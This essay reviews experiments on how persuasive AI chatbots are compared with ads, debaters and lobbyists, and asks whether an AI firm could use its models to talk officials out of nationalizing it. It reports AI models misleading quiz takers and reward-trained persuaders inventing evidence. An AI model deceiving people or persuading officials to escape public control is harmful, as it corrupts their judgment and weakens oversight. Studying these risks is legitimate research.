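AI adds to political campaigns' power to change opinions only if it works better than their existing methods, and as of early 2025 it apparently did not. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with more than 10,000 people. The first compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a three-minute video of a teacher explaining why undocumented students should qualify for lower college fees. The chatbot moved opinion by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and the video moved it by 0.35. The second compared a newer Claude model with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage, and again found no advantage for AI.

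The 2026 benchmark by Chen, Kalla and Le gave a different result with newer models. They tested seven models on 19,145 people in August and November 2025. On immigration, the four models in the August test raised support for the policy by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for an advertisement. On the minimum wage, the models moved about 14 percent of people and an advertisement about 6 percent. Because of a technical fault, the researchers took the advertisement's minimum-wage result from their 2025 study and adjusted it for differences between the two groups of participants. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

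In the November test, each chatbot argued against whatever the participant already believed. The models were roughly twice as effective at winning support for a policy as at talking people out of supporting one. A firm trying to stop a nationalization would be trying to talk people out of supporting it. But supporting each policy was also the more liberal position, so the difference might reflect the kind of people who held each view. The researchers do not claim to know the cause.

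### How long the effects last

A government could take months to decide on a takeover, so a firm would need to make its influence last or keep renewing it. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among the 2,782 people who rated their attitudes again, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. AI still led, but by only 1.5 points. In the charity experiment, the researchers gave people a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later and detected no effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

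Studies with shorter follow-ups found that more of the effect remained. In the 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, about 57 percent of the chatbot's effect remained after five weeks, and the effect of the teacher's video lasted just as well. Lin and colleagues compared each person's later change in candidate preference with their immediate change, and estimated that Americans kept about a third of it after more than a month. When the researchers directly compared people who had talked to chatbots supporting opposing candidates, the remaining difference in preference was of similar size but no longer statistically significant, partly because fewer people had returned.

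Fading matters less if the official acts while still convinced. If a senator votes against a seizure the day after a persuasive conversation, the vote counts even if the senator later has a change of mind. If the decision must pass through several committees, the effect has more time to wear off. Repeated conversations might maintain or even strengthen it, but Hackenburg and colleagues list this among the questions that still need research.

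### False advice and repeated contact

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on repeated contact. Quiz takers answered ten questions while chatting with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human persuader, and earned money for correct answers. The persuader had to argue for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a human or an AI, and might or might not be helpful.

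Claude was more persuasive than humans whether it argued for right or wrong answers. When it argued for the right answer, people chose that answer 89 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for human persuaders. The gap was wider for wrong answers, which people chose 46 percent of the time when Claude argued for them and 35 percent when humans did. People who took the quiz alone got 70 percent of the questions right, while those Claude was trying to mislead got 55 percent. In a second study, the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 did not significantly outperform humans overall, but it was also better than they were at deceiving people.

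Claude's advantage shrank as the quiz went on. It began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about one point with each further question, which would leave it about 4 points ahead at the end. The decline came from the questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After it failed to shake people's confidence in the right answer, their rate of agreement with it fell from 73 percent to 60. The human persuaders had no similar decline.

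This gives a firm a reason to keep its AI honest, because an official would deal with the company many times, and the quiz takers became more suspicious within ten short conversations. But the persuader in the quiz had to be wrong about half the time, which is unusual. The results are therefore little evidence of what would happen if a trusted source misled an official only once.

### Getting people to listen

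All these figures describe people who had the conversation. Outside an experiment, a persuader first has to get someone's attention, and Chen and colleagues estimated what this would cost a political campaign. They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk to a chatbot, and each conversation cost $3.68. If each conversation had a lasting effect of five percentage points, as in their experiment, persuading one voter would cost about $74. Paying people a dollar to chat reduced this to $53, and recruiting them through a survey platform reduced it to $48. The researchers estimated that persuading a voter with ordinary video advertisements would cost $100.

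AI's price advantage over advertisements depends heavily on one assumption. The researchers asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey would carry over to real life. The median answer was 14 percent, but the cost calculation uses the lowest answer, 1 percent, and assumes that the chatbot would lose none of its effect. With the median answer, an advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated how well the chatbot would do outside a survey.

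The figures on attention are more relevant to a firm facing nationalization than the figures on cost. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering a dollar, only 73 (under 1%) exchanged at least two messages with the chatbot. A firm needs to persuade perhaps a few hundred people and could easily spend thousands of dollars on each, so its problem would be access rather than cost.

### How the participants differ from officials

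Everyone in these experiments had volunteered, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that people who would refuse such a conversation might respond differently. Officials determined to take over a company may be especially unwilling to talk to its AI.

The participants also had little to lose by changing their minds. The largest sum at stake in the charity experiment was £1, and nobody had to defend a new opinion to a boss or to voters. An official who drops a plan for nationalization could lose allies, or take the blame if the company later causes a disaster. Higher stakes might make officials more stubborn or more attentive to good arguments, and these experiments don't show which.

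Participants also had little reason to suspect the chatbot of arguing for its owner's benefit. In the 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, people changed their views just as much whether the chatbot presented itself as a human or a machine. Apparent bias may matter more. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they saw it as politically biased. An AI arguing against the nationalization of its own maker has a more obvious interest in the outcome than ChatGPT had in that experiment.

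Finally, participants heard only one side during the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with champion debaters, but each argued to a separate audience. The American voters likewise talked to either the pro-Harris chatbot or the pro-Trump one, not both. An official considering a takeover would also hear from colleagues who wanted it to go ahead.

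## Whether persuasion reaches a ceiling

The AI models in the 2026 experiments moved people by about 13 points in one conversation. That might win over undecided officials, but it probably wouldn't stop a takeover that most of them already wanted. A firm in that position would need later systems to persuade much better, and people disagree about whether they will. Skeptics often say that persuasion "saturates," which can mean four different things:

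- Larger models add less and less persuasive power.
- A single message or conversation can move opinion only so far.
- People resist conclusions that run against their interests.
- Audiences learn to resist.

If the only limit is that larger models stop being more persuasive, a firm can look for other ways to make its AI persuasive. But technical progress may not help at all if people refuse to change their minds whenever their interests are at stake.

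### What larger models add

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on this question, with 76,977 British adults, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. To study the effect of size, the researchers compared 17 models by how much computing their initial training used. The largest used about 64,000 times as much as the smallest.

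Each tenfold increase in computing added 1.59 points to the persuasive effect on average. The leading models of the time started from about 10.6 points, which gives this relationship:

persuasive effect ≈ 10.6 + 1.59 × log₁₀(computing ÷ computing of a leading 2025 model)

A model with ten times the computing power would reach about 12.2 points, and one with a hundred times would reach 13.8. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase, doubling the effect from 10.6 to 21.2 points would take about 6.7 tenfold increases, or roughly 4.6 million times the computing power. This estimate is very uncertain. The true gain per tenfold increase could be anywhere from 1.07 to 2.13 points, so doubling the effect could take between 95,000 and 8 billion times the computing power. Even a 95,000-fold increase is larger than the one from the smallest model in the experiments to the largest.

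These returns diminish steeply, but they have no strict ceiling, because a logarithm never stops rising. In the study's 2025 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues tested for a ceiling by fitting a flexible curve that could have flattened out at the top. It predicted the results no better than the straight line did.

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers came closer to finding a ceiling. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 25,982 Americans read either no message or a short one about a policy, written by a person or by one of 24 AI models. Messages from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points. A model with 7 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) did about as well as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which were probably at least 40 times larger.

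Larger models seemed to persuade better only because they more reliably wrote clear text that stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Once the researchers accounted for this, size no longer predicted persuasiveness. The best models already had perfect scores on these basics, so the researchers expected little further gain and estimated a ceiling of about 12 points. They warned that the ceiling could be higher for models trained to persuade, which they did not test.

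Such forecasts depend heavily on the choice of curve. The straight line in the preprint implies a gain of about 2.9 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. The published version, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), compares several curves. The best-fitting curve predicts a gain of less than one point from 300 billion parameters to 3 trillion, according to Bocconi University, where one of the researchers works.

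Part of that limit came from the format, because readers of a fixed message cannot ask questions or object. In the *Levers* experiments, a written message from GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them 2.9 points more. For the larger GPT-4.5, the message moved people by 6.9 points and a conversation moved them 3.6 points more.

Developers also change more than size between models. Newer models have beaten the campaign advertisements that older ones only matched, and Chen and colleagues attribute this to general gains in capability. Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable link between size and persuasion among the commercial models in the *Levers* experiments. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people's opinions by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok-3, which were both probably much larger. The March version also beat the August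 2024 version of GPT-4o by 3.5 points in a direct comparison, although the two were thought to be the same size. OpenAI therefore gained more from changing post-training than the formula predicts from a hundredfold increase in computing.

### What training and instructions add

In the *Levers* experiments, post-training increased persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent, and instructions increased it by as much as 27 percent. Hackenburg and colleagues tried two kinds of post-training designed for persuasion. One trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round, and it made no clear difference.

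In the other, they used more than 56,000 conversations to train a second AI to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one predicted to change the listener's mind most. This added an average of 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of two open models, which had averaged 7.3. The smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An AI firm's rivals could use the same cheap method to catch up.

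The method added only 0.6 points to commercial models, which started from 9.8. That could be a sign of a ceiling, but the researchers suggest that a highly trained model may write 12 very similar drafts, leaving the system little to choose from.

The most effective instruction, to argue with facts and evidence, produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the AI was given no strategy. Telling the AI to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to draw out the listener's views before arguing, worked worse than giving it no strategy. The advantage of facts may depend on the model, since Chen and colleagues used the same instruction with newer models and found no overall benefit.

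In the *Levers* experiments, the methods that made AI more persuasive mostly worked by making it offer more information. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain in persuasion of about 0.3 points. But accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

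The false claims were probably a by-product and did not themselves persuade people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A firm might therefore keep most of the persuasive effect if it could check its AI's claims before officials saw them.

More intensive training can also teach an AI to invent evidence. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to play prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. The reward depended on how far the model moved a juror, played by another AI, toward conviction.

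A stubborn juror began by putting the probability of conviction at 10 percent. The smaller prosecutor at first raised that estimate by 49 percentage points, and after only 100 rounds of training raised it by 86, close to the maximum of 90. Over the same training, the number of invented claims grew from about one per trial to more than six, and they became easier to recognize as false. Wei and colleagues reduced the problem by penalizing dishonest tactics and giving the models examples of honest persuasion, though there was a trade-off with persuasiveness.

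The speed of the improvement suggests that further training could make AI much more persuasive. But an AI juror may have weaknesses that people lack. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), a study of how to protect people from persuasive AI, cautions that tests of one AI on another do not directly reflect how susceptible humans are. Training on human reactions would be slower and more expensive, and a firm is unlikely to have thousands of officials to practice on.

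### How far one conversation can go

To estimate what current methods could achieve together, Hackenburg and colleagues used machine learning to pick out the 500 conversations in their data that they expected to be most persuasive. These conversations had an average effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed. Those people had more room to move, so the larger figure doesn't mean they were easier to persuade. The AI made about 22 checkable claims in each conversation, and 30 percent were inaccurate.

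The later experiments with debaters suggest why a single conversation may not become much more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the persuasive effect grew with the logarithm of the number of claims. Unrestricted AI made about three times as many claims as the AI held to human speed and length, which had only tied with the coached debaters, and the extra claims added about 4 points to its effect. If the same pattern continued, doubling the unrestricted AI's effect of roughly 14 points would take about 1,500 claims in one conversation, more than anyone could absorb in a quarter of an hour. An AI that persuades mainly by supplying information will therefore be limited by the listener's time and attention, however intelligent it is.

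Tailoring claims to each listener might get around this, but it has achieved little so far. In the *Levers* experiments, models received a person's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions also details such as age, education and party. Tailoring added an average of 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than one point.

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues also found that neither tailoring a message nor holding a conversation was clearly better than a generic message. In May 2024 they ran two experiments with a total of 3,681 Americans, one on immigration and one on teachers expressing political views in class. Some participants served as controls. Others read a message from GPT-4, either generic or tailored to them, and the rest had a six-turn conversation with it, in which it either argued directly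 or encouraged them to find their own reasons to change position. All four approaches moved opinion by roughly 2.5 to 4 points.

Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of two points or more, so they would have missed a gain from tailoring as small as the one in the *Levers* experiments. Their result for conversation is harder to reconcile with *Levers*, which found a gain of about 3 points. The disagreement may be because Argyle and colleagues used an older model and only two topics, both very divisive in America.

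Neither group tested the kind of tailoring a firm could do for an official. A firm could study a senator's votes, speeches, donors and staff, and learn far more than it would from a survey form. That might help if the senator had an unusual objection that the firm could answer. But the small gains from tailoring suggest that the same few arguments work on almost everyone, in which case the extra information would help less.

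A firm might also hope that small effects would add up over many conversations. About 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect in the *Levers* experiments remained after a month, so later conversations could build on it. But in the field experiment reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), an AI assistant argued for one side of the debate on universal basic income without announcing that it was trying to persuade. It had little effect on participants' views, and people near the middle of the opinion scale were no easier to move than those with stronger opinions. This may be because ordinary requests gave the assistant few natural openings to bring up basic income. An AI helping officials with technology policy would have more openings to discuss who should own AI companies.

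### Vigilance and self-interest

The psychologist Hugo Mercier has given the fullest theory of why persuasion might have a limit. *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) argues that people are much less gullible than commonly thought. They compare what they hear with what they already believe, judge the arguments, and consider whether the speaker is competent and has something to gain. They need to, because a listener who believed everything would be easy to exploit and would eventually do better to stop listening. On this view, propaganda and advertising mostly succeed when people were already inclined to accept the message.

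Research on election campaigns supports Mercier's view. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 field experiments and added nine of their own. Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising had no effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. They found effects in two rare circumstances. Campaigns changed voters' choices when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested heavily in finding persuadable voters. Contacting voters long before election day also had an effect when researchers measured it immediately, but that effect faded.

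General elections are an especially hard test of persuasion, because voters know the parties well and hear from both sides for months. People were less familiar with many of the policies in the AI experiments. Kalla is also one of the researchers who later found that AI chatbots could change opinions on immigration and the minimum wage. That finding is compatible with Kalla's earlier one if people are persuadable on unfamiliar questions but hard to move once they have taken sides, as the chatbot experiments before elections also suggested.

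Mercier's theory also allows for a lot of persuasion by argument, because people who judge the reasons they hear should change their minds when they hear good ones. This may be why facts worked so well in the *Levers* experiments. The theory fits less well with the debater experiments, where participants could hardly tell when their partner was making false claims. They may not have bothered to check, since they lost nothing by being wrong.

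No experiment has tried to persuade people to accept something that would seriously harm them. Researchers could not ethically run one, so the evidence is limited to small sacrifices. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had AI ask British adults to sign real petitions with their name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

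The conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most people to sign a petition. Arguing from information was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures. AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, but led people to sign mainly if they already supported it. Any limit on how much AI can change opinions may therefore be a poor guide to how much it can influence what people do. A firm might gain more by getting sympathetic officials to speak up than by changing the minds of those who want to nationalize it.

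It is also unclear whether leaving a firm alone would go against an official's interests. A legislator with AI workers among their constituents may benefit from opposing a takeover, while an intelligence chief whose agency would run the nationalized company may lose power by opposing it. If self-interest does limit how far officials can be persuaded, it would protect the state only where the officials in charge stand to gain from nationalization.

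### Learning to resist

People can learn to resist AI persuasion, at least for a short time. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, briefly warned some participants that people can instruct AI to persuade and that AI may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced the change in people's beliefs by about 48 percent but did not significantly reduce their trust in AI generally. *Train Yourself as an LLM* reports that a 15-minute exercise in which people played an AI model in training also made them less likely to be persuaded.

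Knowing that an AI wrote a message does not seem to make people less persuaded by it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which messages about policy moved opinion by 9.7 percentage points on average. Almost 95 percent of the people who saw a label naming the author as an AI or a human believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far the messages moved them. Unlike the warning that worked, the labels gave people no reason to doubt what they were reading.

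If a warning halved the AI's effect in the debater experiments, that effect would fall to 6 or 7 points, below the 8.3 that debaters achieved without a warning. But a similar warning about human persuaders might weaken them too, so the AI could still be more persuasive. Officials have probably already learned to be wary of lobbyists, and may be as wary of a lobbyist's AI.

Learned resistance also differs from the other limits because it can strengthen or weaken. People may forget a warning after months of using a helpful system, and developers may find approaches that don't make people suspicious. Orchinik and Rand tested only a single brief warning, so nobody knows whether greater caution among audiences would offset more persuasive AI over a longer period.

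### Whether evolution has already found the limit

Some people in online discussions about AI think humans are already close to the best possible persuaders. Our ancestors had more children if they could talk others into alliances, marriage or sharing food, so evolution had a long time to improve the skill. Being good at advanced mathematics gave them no comparable advantage. On this view, AI should surpass humans in mathematics and programming long before it surpasses them in persuasion, if it ever does.

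A common reply is that some people are far more persuasive than average, and even the best of them may not have reached the limit. A few founders of religions, cult leaders and dictators have inspired devotion that most people could not. An AI could combine their different strengths, remember everything about the listener, never lose its temper, and test many possible replies on a simulation of the person before choosing one.

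In the debater experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found little sign of such exceptional talent. Within each group of human persuaders, individuals typically differed from the average by only about 0.7 points, and the best person was still much less persuasive than the AI. A cult leader's influence may depend on months of contact, physical presence, a loyal group or control over followers' lives. AI can already produce voices and video, and it could recruit a charismatic human to help, but a firm could not isolate a cabinet secretary from friends and family.

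The *Levers* experiments also tried a crude form of testing replies on a simulated listener. An AI chose among draft replies, which improved the best models' results by less than a point. A better simulation might plan several turns ahead and consider very different approaches. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that their method would have done better if it could also have chosen between strategies.

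AI has already beaten the best humans at persuasion in text conversations, so the evolutionary argument is wrong if it means that machines cannot do this. But the argument is consistent with how AI won, by writing far more and far faster than any person can. Evolution may have brought people near the limit of how persuasive a few sentences can be, but no one can type 300 words in a second. Listeners also evolved to deal with other humans, so they may have poor defenses against a machine that never runs out of facts.

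The data support diminishing returns to model size and, more tentatively, a limit on how much one text conversation can persuade someone by supplying more information. They also show that people can become harder to persuade, but not how long this lasts. They cannot show whether people would resist a conclusion if accepting it meant losing a lot, or how persuasive large-scale training on human reactions would make an AI. A firm that expected its AI to become nearly irresistible would be relying on methods that nobody has yet shown to work on people.

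## How officials respond to lobbying and advice

Officials spend much of their working lives listening to people who want something from them. For the second premise to hold, an AI would have to keep its persuasive advantage with this audience, on a matter vital to the state. Political scientists have run randomized experiments with briefings, phone calls and invitations to test how persuadable officials are. Humans did all the persuading, and none of the officials worked in defense or intelligence, so the results are only indirect evidence about an AI firm. However, they mostly concern what officials did in their jobs, which the chatbot experiments could not measure.

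### The same briefing from an advocate and a staffer

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four field experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures between March 2016 and March 2018. The lobbyists were a citizen advocate, a private college's own lobbyist and the president of a trade association of colleges. All three already had good connections in the legislature and worked on real proposals that mattered to them or their employers.

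The first experiment covered 81 members of a Southern state's lower house and 16 bills to help veterans. Every bill had some drawback. One would have reduced state revenue by cutting income tax for disabled veterans, and business groups opposed another that encouraged paid leave on Veterans Day. Some legislators met the citizen advocate, a disabled veteran who had once been an intern in the legislature and hosted a public-access television show. Others met a staffer from the legislature's Veterans' Caucus, a group of members interested in veterans' issues.

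The researchers randomly chose who met whom and which four bills each meeting would cover. The advocate and the staffer gave the same information in person at the legislators' offices. Camp and colleagues then recorded which bills each legislator cosponsored, or publicly signed on to support. Legislators cosponsored 16.3 percent of the bills on which nobody had briefed them, 13.5 percent of those the advocate had briefed them on, and 26.7 percent of those the staffer had briefed them on.

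Support was about 10 points higher after the staffer's briefings than without a briefing, mostly because two bills that were popular anyway happened to come up more often in those briefings than in the control group. Suppose 60 percent of legislators cosponsor one bill and 10 percent cosponsor another, whether or not anyone briefs them. If the popular bill makes up three quarters of the staffer's briefings but only half of the control group, support will be 47.5 percent after a briefing and 35 percent without one, even though the briefings had no effect. Camp and colleagues corrected for this with a regression that compares legislators' support for the same bill with and without a briefing.

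| Who made the case | How | Sign of support | Support without briefing | Support with briefing | Corrected difference in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative staffer, 2016 | Meeting | Cosponsoring | 16.3% | 26.7% | +4.0 (3.1) |
| Citizen advocate, 2016 | Meeting | Cosponsoring | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 (2.1) |
| College lobbyist, 2016 | Email | Tweeting | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 (1.4) |
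| College lobbyist, 2017 | Email and post | Tweeting | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 (1.7) |
| Trade association president, 2018 | Email | Tweeting | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 (0.0) |

The staffer's corrected effect of 4 points is not statistically significant. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five, and the margin of error runs from about −2 to +10 points. The advocate's runs from about −5 to +3 points, so the two ranges overlap. Camp and colleagues conclude that the information was influential when it came from the staffer, but this experiment alone can't show that. Because it used only one advocate and one staffer, it also can't separate the effect of the job from the effect of the person. The staffer may have been better at explaining bills.

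An experiment from the previous year makes the staffer's effect more believable. In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) had the same staffer brief 76 members of the same legislature on veterans' bills. Cosponsorship rose from 8.1 percent to 13.5 percent, and after a similar correction the effect was still 5 points, with a margin of error running from 1.6 to 8.4 points. The average of the two corrected estimates, weighted toward the more precise one, is a little under 5 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. There is no comparable second experiment for the advocate.

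The three email experiments are weaker evidence than they look. They took place in a Northern state with a full-time, well-paid legislature, where lobbyists asked members to tweet their support for college funding. Hardly any did. In 2016 the difference between 2.9 and 1.4 percent was six tweets versus three. In the first two experiments, lobbyists also asked the control group to tweet but did not send it the research report, so the comparison measures only the report's added effect. The results would still discourage a lobbyist, because a professional with a real stake sent legislators relevant facts two years in a row with no measurable effect.

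### Why the sender matters

Camp and colleagues suggest that legislators find nonpartisan staff more credible than outside advocates. If so, the legislators were applying a source discount, meaning they gave the advocates' messages less weight because they knew the advocates had an interest in the outcome.

It can be rational for officials to discount an AI firm's warnings about nationalization. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50 percent chance that nationalizing the firm would make its models easier to steal, and the firm warns that it would. If the official believes the firm would say this whether or not it was true, the warning carries no information, and the estimate should stay at 50 percent. If the same warning comes from an adviser who would give it nine times in ten if the danger were real and three times in ten if it were not, the estimate should rise to 75 percent.

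Better writing would not change this calculation, because the official already expected the firm to make its case as well as it could. Camp and colleagues mention that, according to theories of lobbying, information the official can verify and repeated dealings between the two sides might change it. An AI could help by assembling evidence that the official's staff can check themselves. Repeated dealings favor firms that have been candid in the past, including about their own failures.

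One bill in Zelizer's experiment contained a serious drafting error, and the staffer's briefing on the bill was critical. Legislators who heard the briefing were 16 percentage points less likely to cosponsor the bill and 17 points less likely to vote for it than those who did not hear it, 93 percent of whom voted for it. Zelizer cautions against reading much into a single bill that nobody had planned to analyze separately. But this is the only result in these experiments in which information turned officials against a proposal, which is what a firm facing nationalization would want. The information came from a staffer who had supplied favorable information about the other bills and had no stake in defeating this one.

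Even the staffer's briefings worked mainly on legislators who had often supported the same sponsor's other bills, and had little effect on those who rarely had. AI had likewise won petition signatures mainly from people who already agreed.

Legislators also say that who is advising them matters. *Hearing from all sides* (Moreland-Russell, Barbero and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey of 862 state legislators on how testimony at committee hearings affects them. About 81 percent said it had at least some influence, but only 6 percent said it changed their vote. Among those it influenced, the most common reasons concerned the presenter, especially the person's credibility and knowledge of the subject. Politicians may not notice, or want to admit, how often a witness changes their mind, so the 6 percent probably reflects how they like to see themselves more than how they vote.

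### Advice that mayors acted on

Heads of government can act on advice without first assembling a majority. The experiments closest to this situation took place in Brazil, where mayors have considerable power over local policy. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues asked 764 local officials, most of them mayors, how much a program for young children would improve test scores in their town. The officials could then give up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States in return for the result of a real study. On average, they gave up tickets worth about $36.

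Hjort and colleagues found that officials who saw a study's result moved their estimate roughly a third of the way toward it, and gave more weight to larger studies. About a quarter did not change their estimate at all. The researchers found little sign that officials resisted results that contradicted their existing beliefs, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to persuade them with evidence.

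For their second experiment, the researchers worked with a national association of municipalities. They randomly chose 881 of the 1,818 mayors at its convention and invited them to a 45-minute session on the benefits of sending taxpayers reminder letters. About 38 percent of them came. When the researchers telephoned town halls 15 to 24 months later, 32 percent of the towns in the control group were using reminders. Attending the session raised the chance of using them by 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

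Those 10 points are the estimated effect on mayors who attended. Because keen mayors were probably more likely to come, Hjort and colleagues compared all the invited mayors with all the uninvited ones, then scaled up the difference to allow for those who stayed away. Before scaling, the difference was only about 4 points, which is the effect of an invitation alone. A firm's AI would likewise have a smaller average effect if most officials declined to talk to it.

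This effect was still visible after more than a year, whereas most of AI's effect on the British public had disappeared within ten months. One likely reason is that a policy, such as a town hall's reminder letters, can continue even if the mayor is no longer convinced of it. A decision to drop a nationalization plan might also last, but officials could revive the plan after the next alarming incident.

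The mayors had good reason to trust what they heard. Their own association hosted the session, the researchers came from well-known universities, and neither had anything to sell. Reminder letters are cheap and uncontroversial, and they bring in money. Hjort and colleagues warn that mayors might respond differently to the same research from another source, and that changing their beliefs might not lead them so readily to adopt a costly or politically sensitive policy.

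### Access, dinners and constituents

A source has to get an official's attention before its credibility can matter. Kalla and Broockman, in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, tested whether being a donor helps people get meetings. A liberal advocacy group, CREDO Action, emailed 191 congressional offices asking them to meet some of its local members about a bill to ban a chemical. The emails were identical except that some described the members as campaign donors and others as constituents. A member of Congress or chief of staff attended for 8 of the 64 offices told that the members were donors, and for 3 of the 127 told that they were constituents.

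More than half of the offices granted no meeting. The experiment also provides almost no evidence about persuasion, because only nine representatives later cosponsored the bill, in equal proportions across the two groups. AI companies need less help getting meetings, since they met the president's SI Force in December. But such meetings go to their executives and lobbyists, so an AI would have to work through them or persuade officials to read something it wrote.

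The setting of a meeting may matter as much as its content. For *Social Lobbying* (2022), Grose, Lopez and colleagues had a lobbying firm randomly divide California's state legislators into three groups. The firm requested office meetings with one group, invited another to a restaurant and did not contact the third. The lobbyist made the same request in both places, asking the legislator or a staff member to support a policy on social media.

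*When lobbyists and legislators socialize*, published by Good Authority, reports that legislators in the restaurant group supported the policy over 25 points more often than those in either of the other groups. Camp and colleagues give the effect as 12 points. The larger figure may describe only those who came to the restaurant, and the smaller one everybody invited. On either figure, lobbying at the restaurant raised support, while providing information in the office made no clear difference. The researchers think people are more receptive when they are relaxed and have time to form personal ties. An AI that persuades by supplying more facts has no obvious substitute for socializing in person, though it could brief a lobbyist before a dinner with officials.

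Constituents seem to influence legislators more easily than lobbyists do. According to Camp and colleagues, a 2020 field experiment by Yan found that state legislators were no more likely to support an interest group's bill after a call from its staff, while calls from constituents had some effect. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) describes a similar experiment in Michigan, where a campaign for an anti-bullying law phoned voters and connected willing ones to their legislator's office. Legislators in the groups assigned to receive calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. Aiming for 65 calls rather than 22 made no difference.

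An AI firm could first win over voters, who would then call their representatives. The evidence that AI can persuade the public is much better than the evidence that it can persuade officials. But changing public opinion would help the firm only if officials paid attention to it. Legislators may also respond to polls. Butler and Nickerson, in *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, sent half of New Mexico's legislators survey results from their own districts before a vote on the governor's spending plans, and those legislators voted more in line with local opinion. However, Kalla (2018), in *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites*, found in another field experiment that most state legislators did not care to learn what the public thought.

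Employees could also make the firm's case, and congressional staff may trust them more than their obvious self-interest would suggest. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, asked senior aides to imagine that their office had received letters about a bill. When the letters came from employees of a large local company, 62 percent of aides considered them at least somewhat representative of constituents' opinions, compared with 34 percent for letters from ordinary constituents and 29 percent for letters from members of a nonprofit group.

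These groups contained only 17 to 36 aides each, and the researchers had not registered their hypotheses in advance. The aides were also judging whether the letters reflected local opinion, not whether the writers were right about the bill. Still, the result suggests that officials don't discount every message with a business interest behind it. They may see a company's employees as voters who could lose their jobs, but its lobbyist as someone paid to argue for the company. A frontier AI firm employs far fewer people than a carmaker, and most of them live in a few places, so letters from its staff would count as local opinion in only a few offices.

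### Whether officials would discount an AI

An AI speaking for a firm might escape the source discount if people thought of machines as neutral. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025) describes four experiments by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek in which people read an argument against their own position on a policy. Everyone read the same argument, but some believed a person had written it and others believed an AI had. Those who believed it came from an AI were more open to it, more willing to share such arguments and look for more information, and less hostile toward the other side.

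Participants were more receptive to AI partly because they assumed it was knowledgeable, unbiased and not trying to persuade them. An official who knew that a firm had built and instructed the AI could not reasonably assume that it was unbiased or that it was not trying to persuade. The experiments also measured people's willingness to listen, not whether they changed their minds. In the earlier labeling experiment, telling people that an AI had written a message did not significantly change how much it persuaded them. The label might therefore lead someone who would have ignored a lobbyist to read a firm's argument, without making the argument more convincing.

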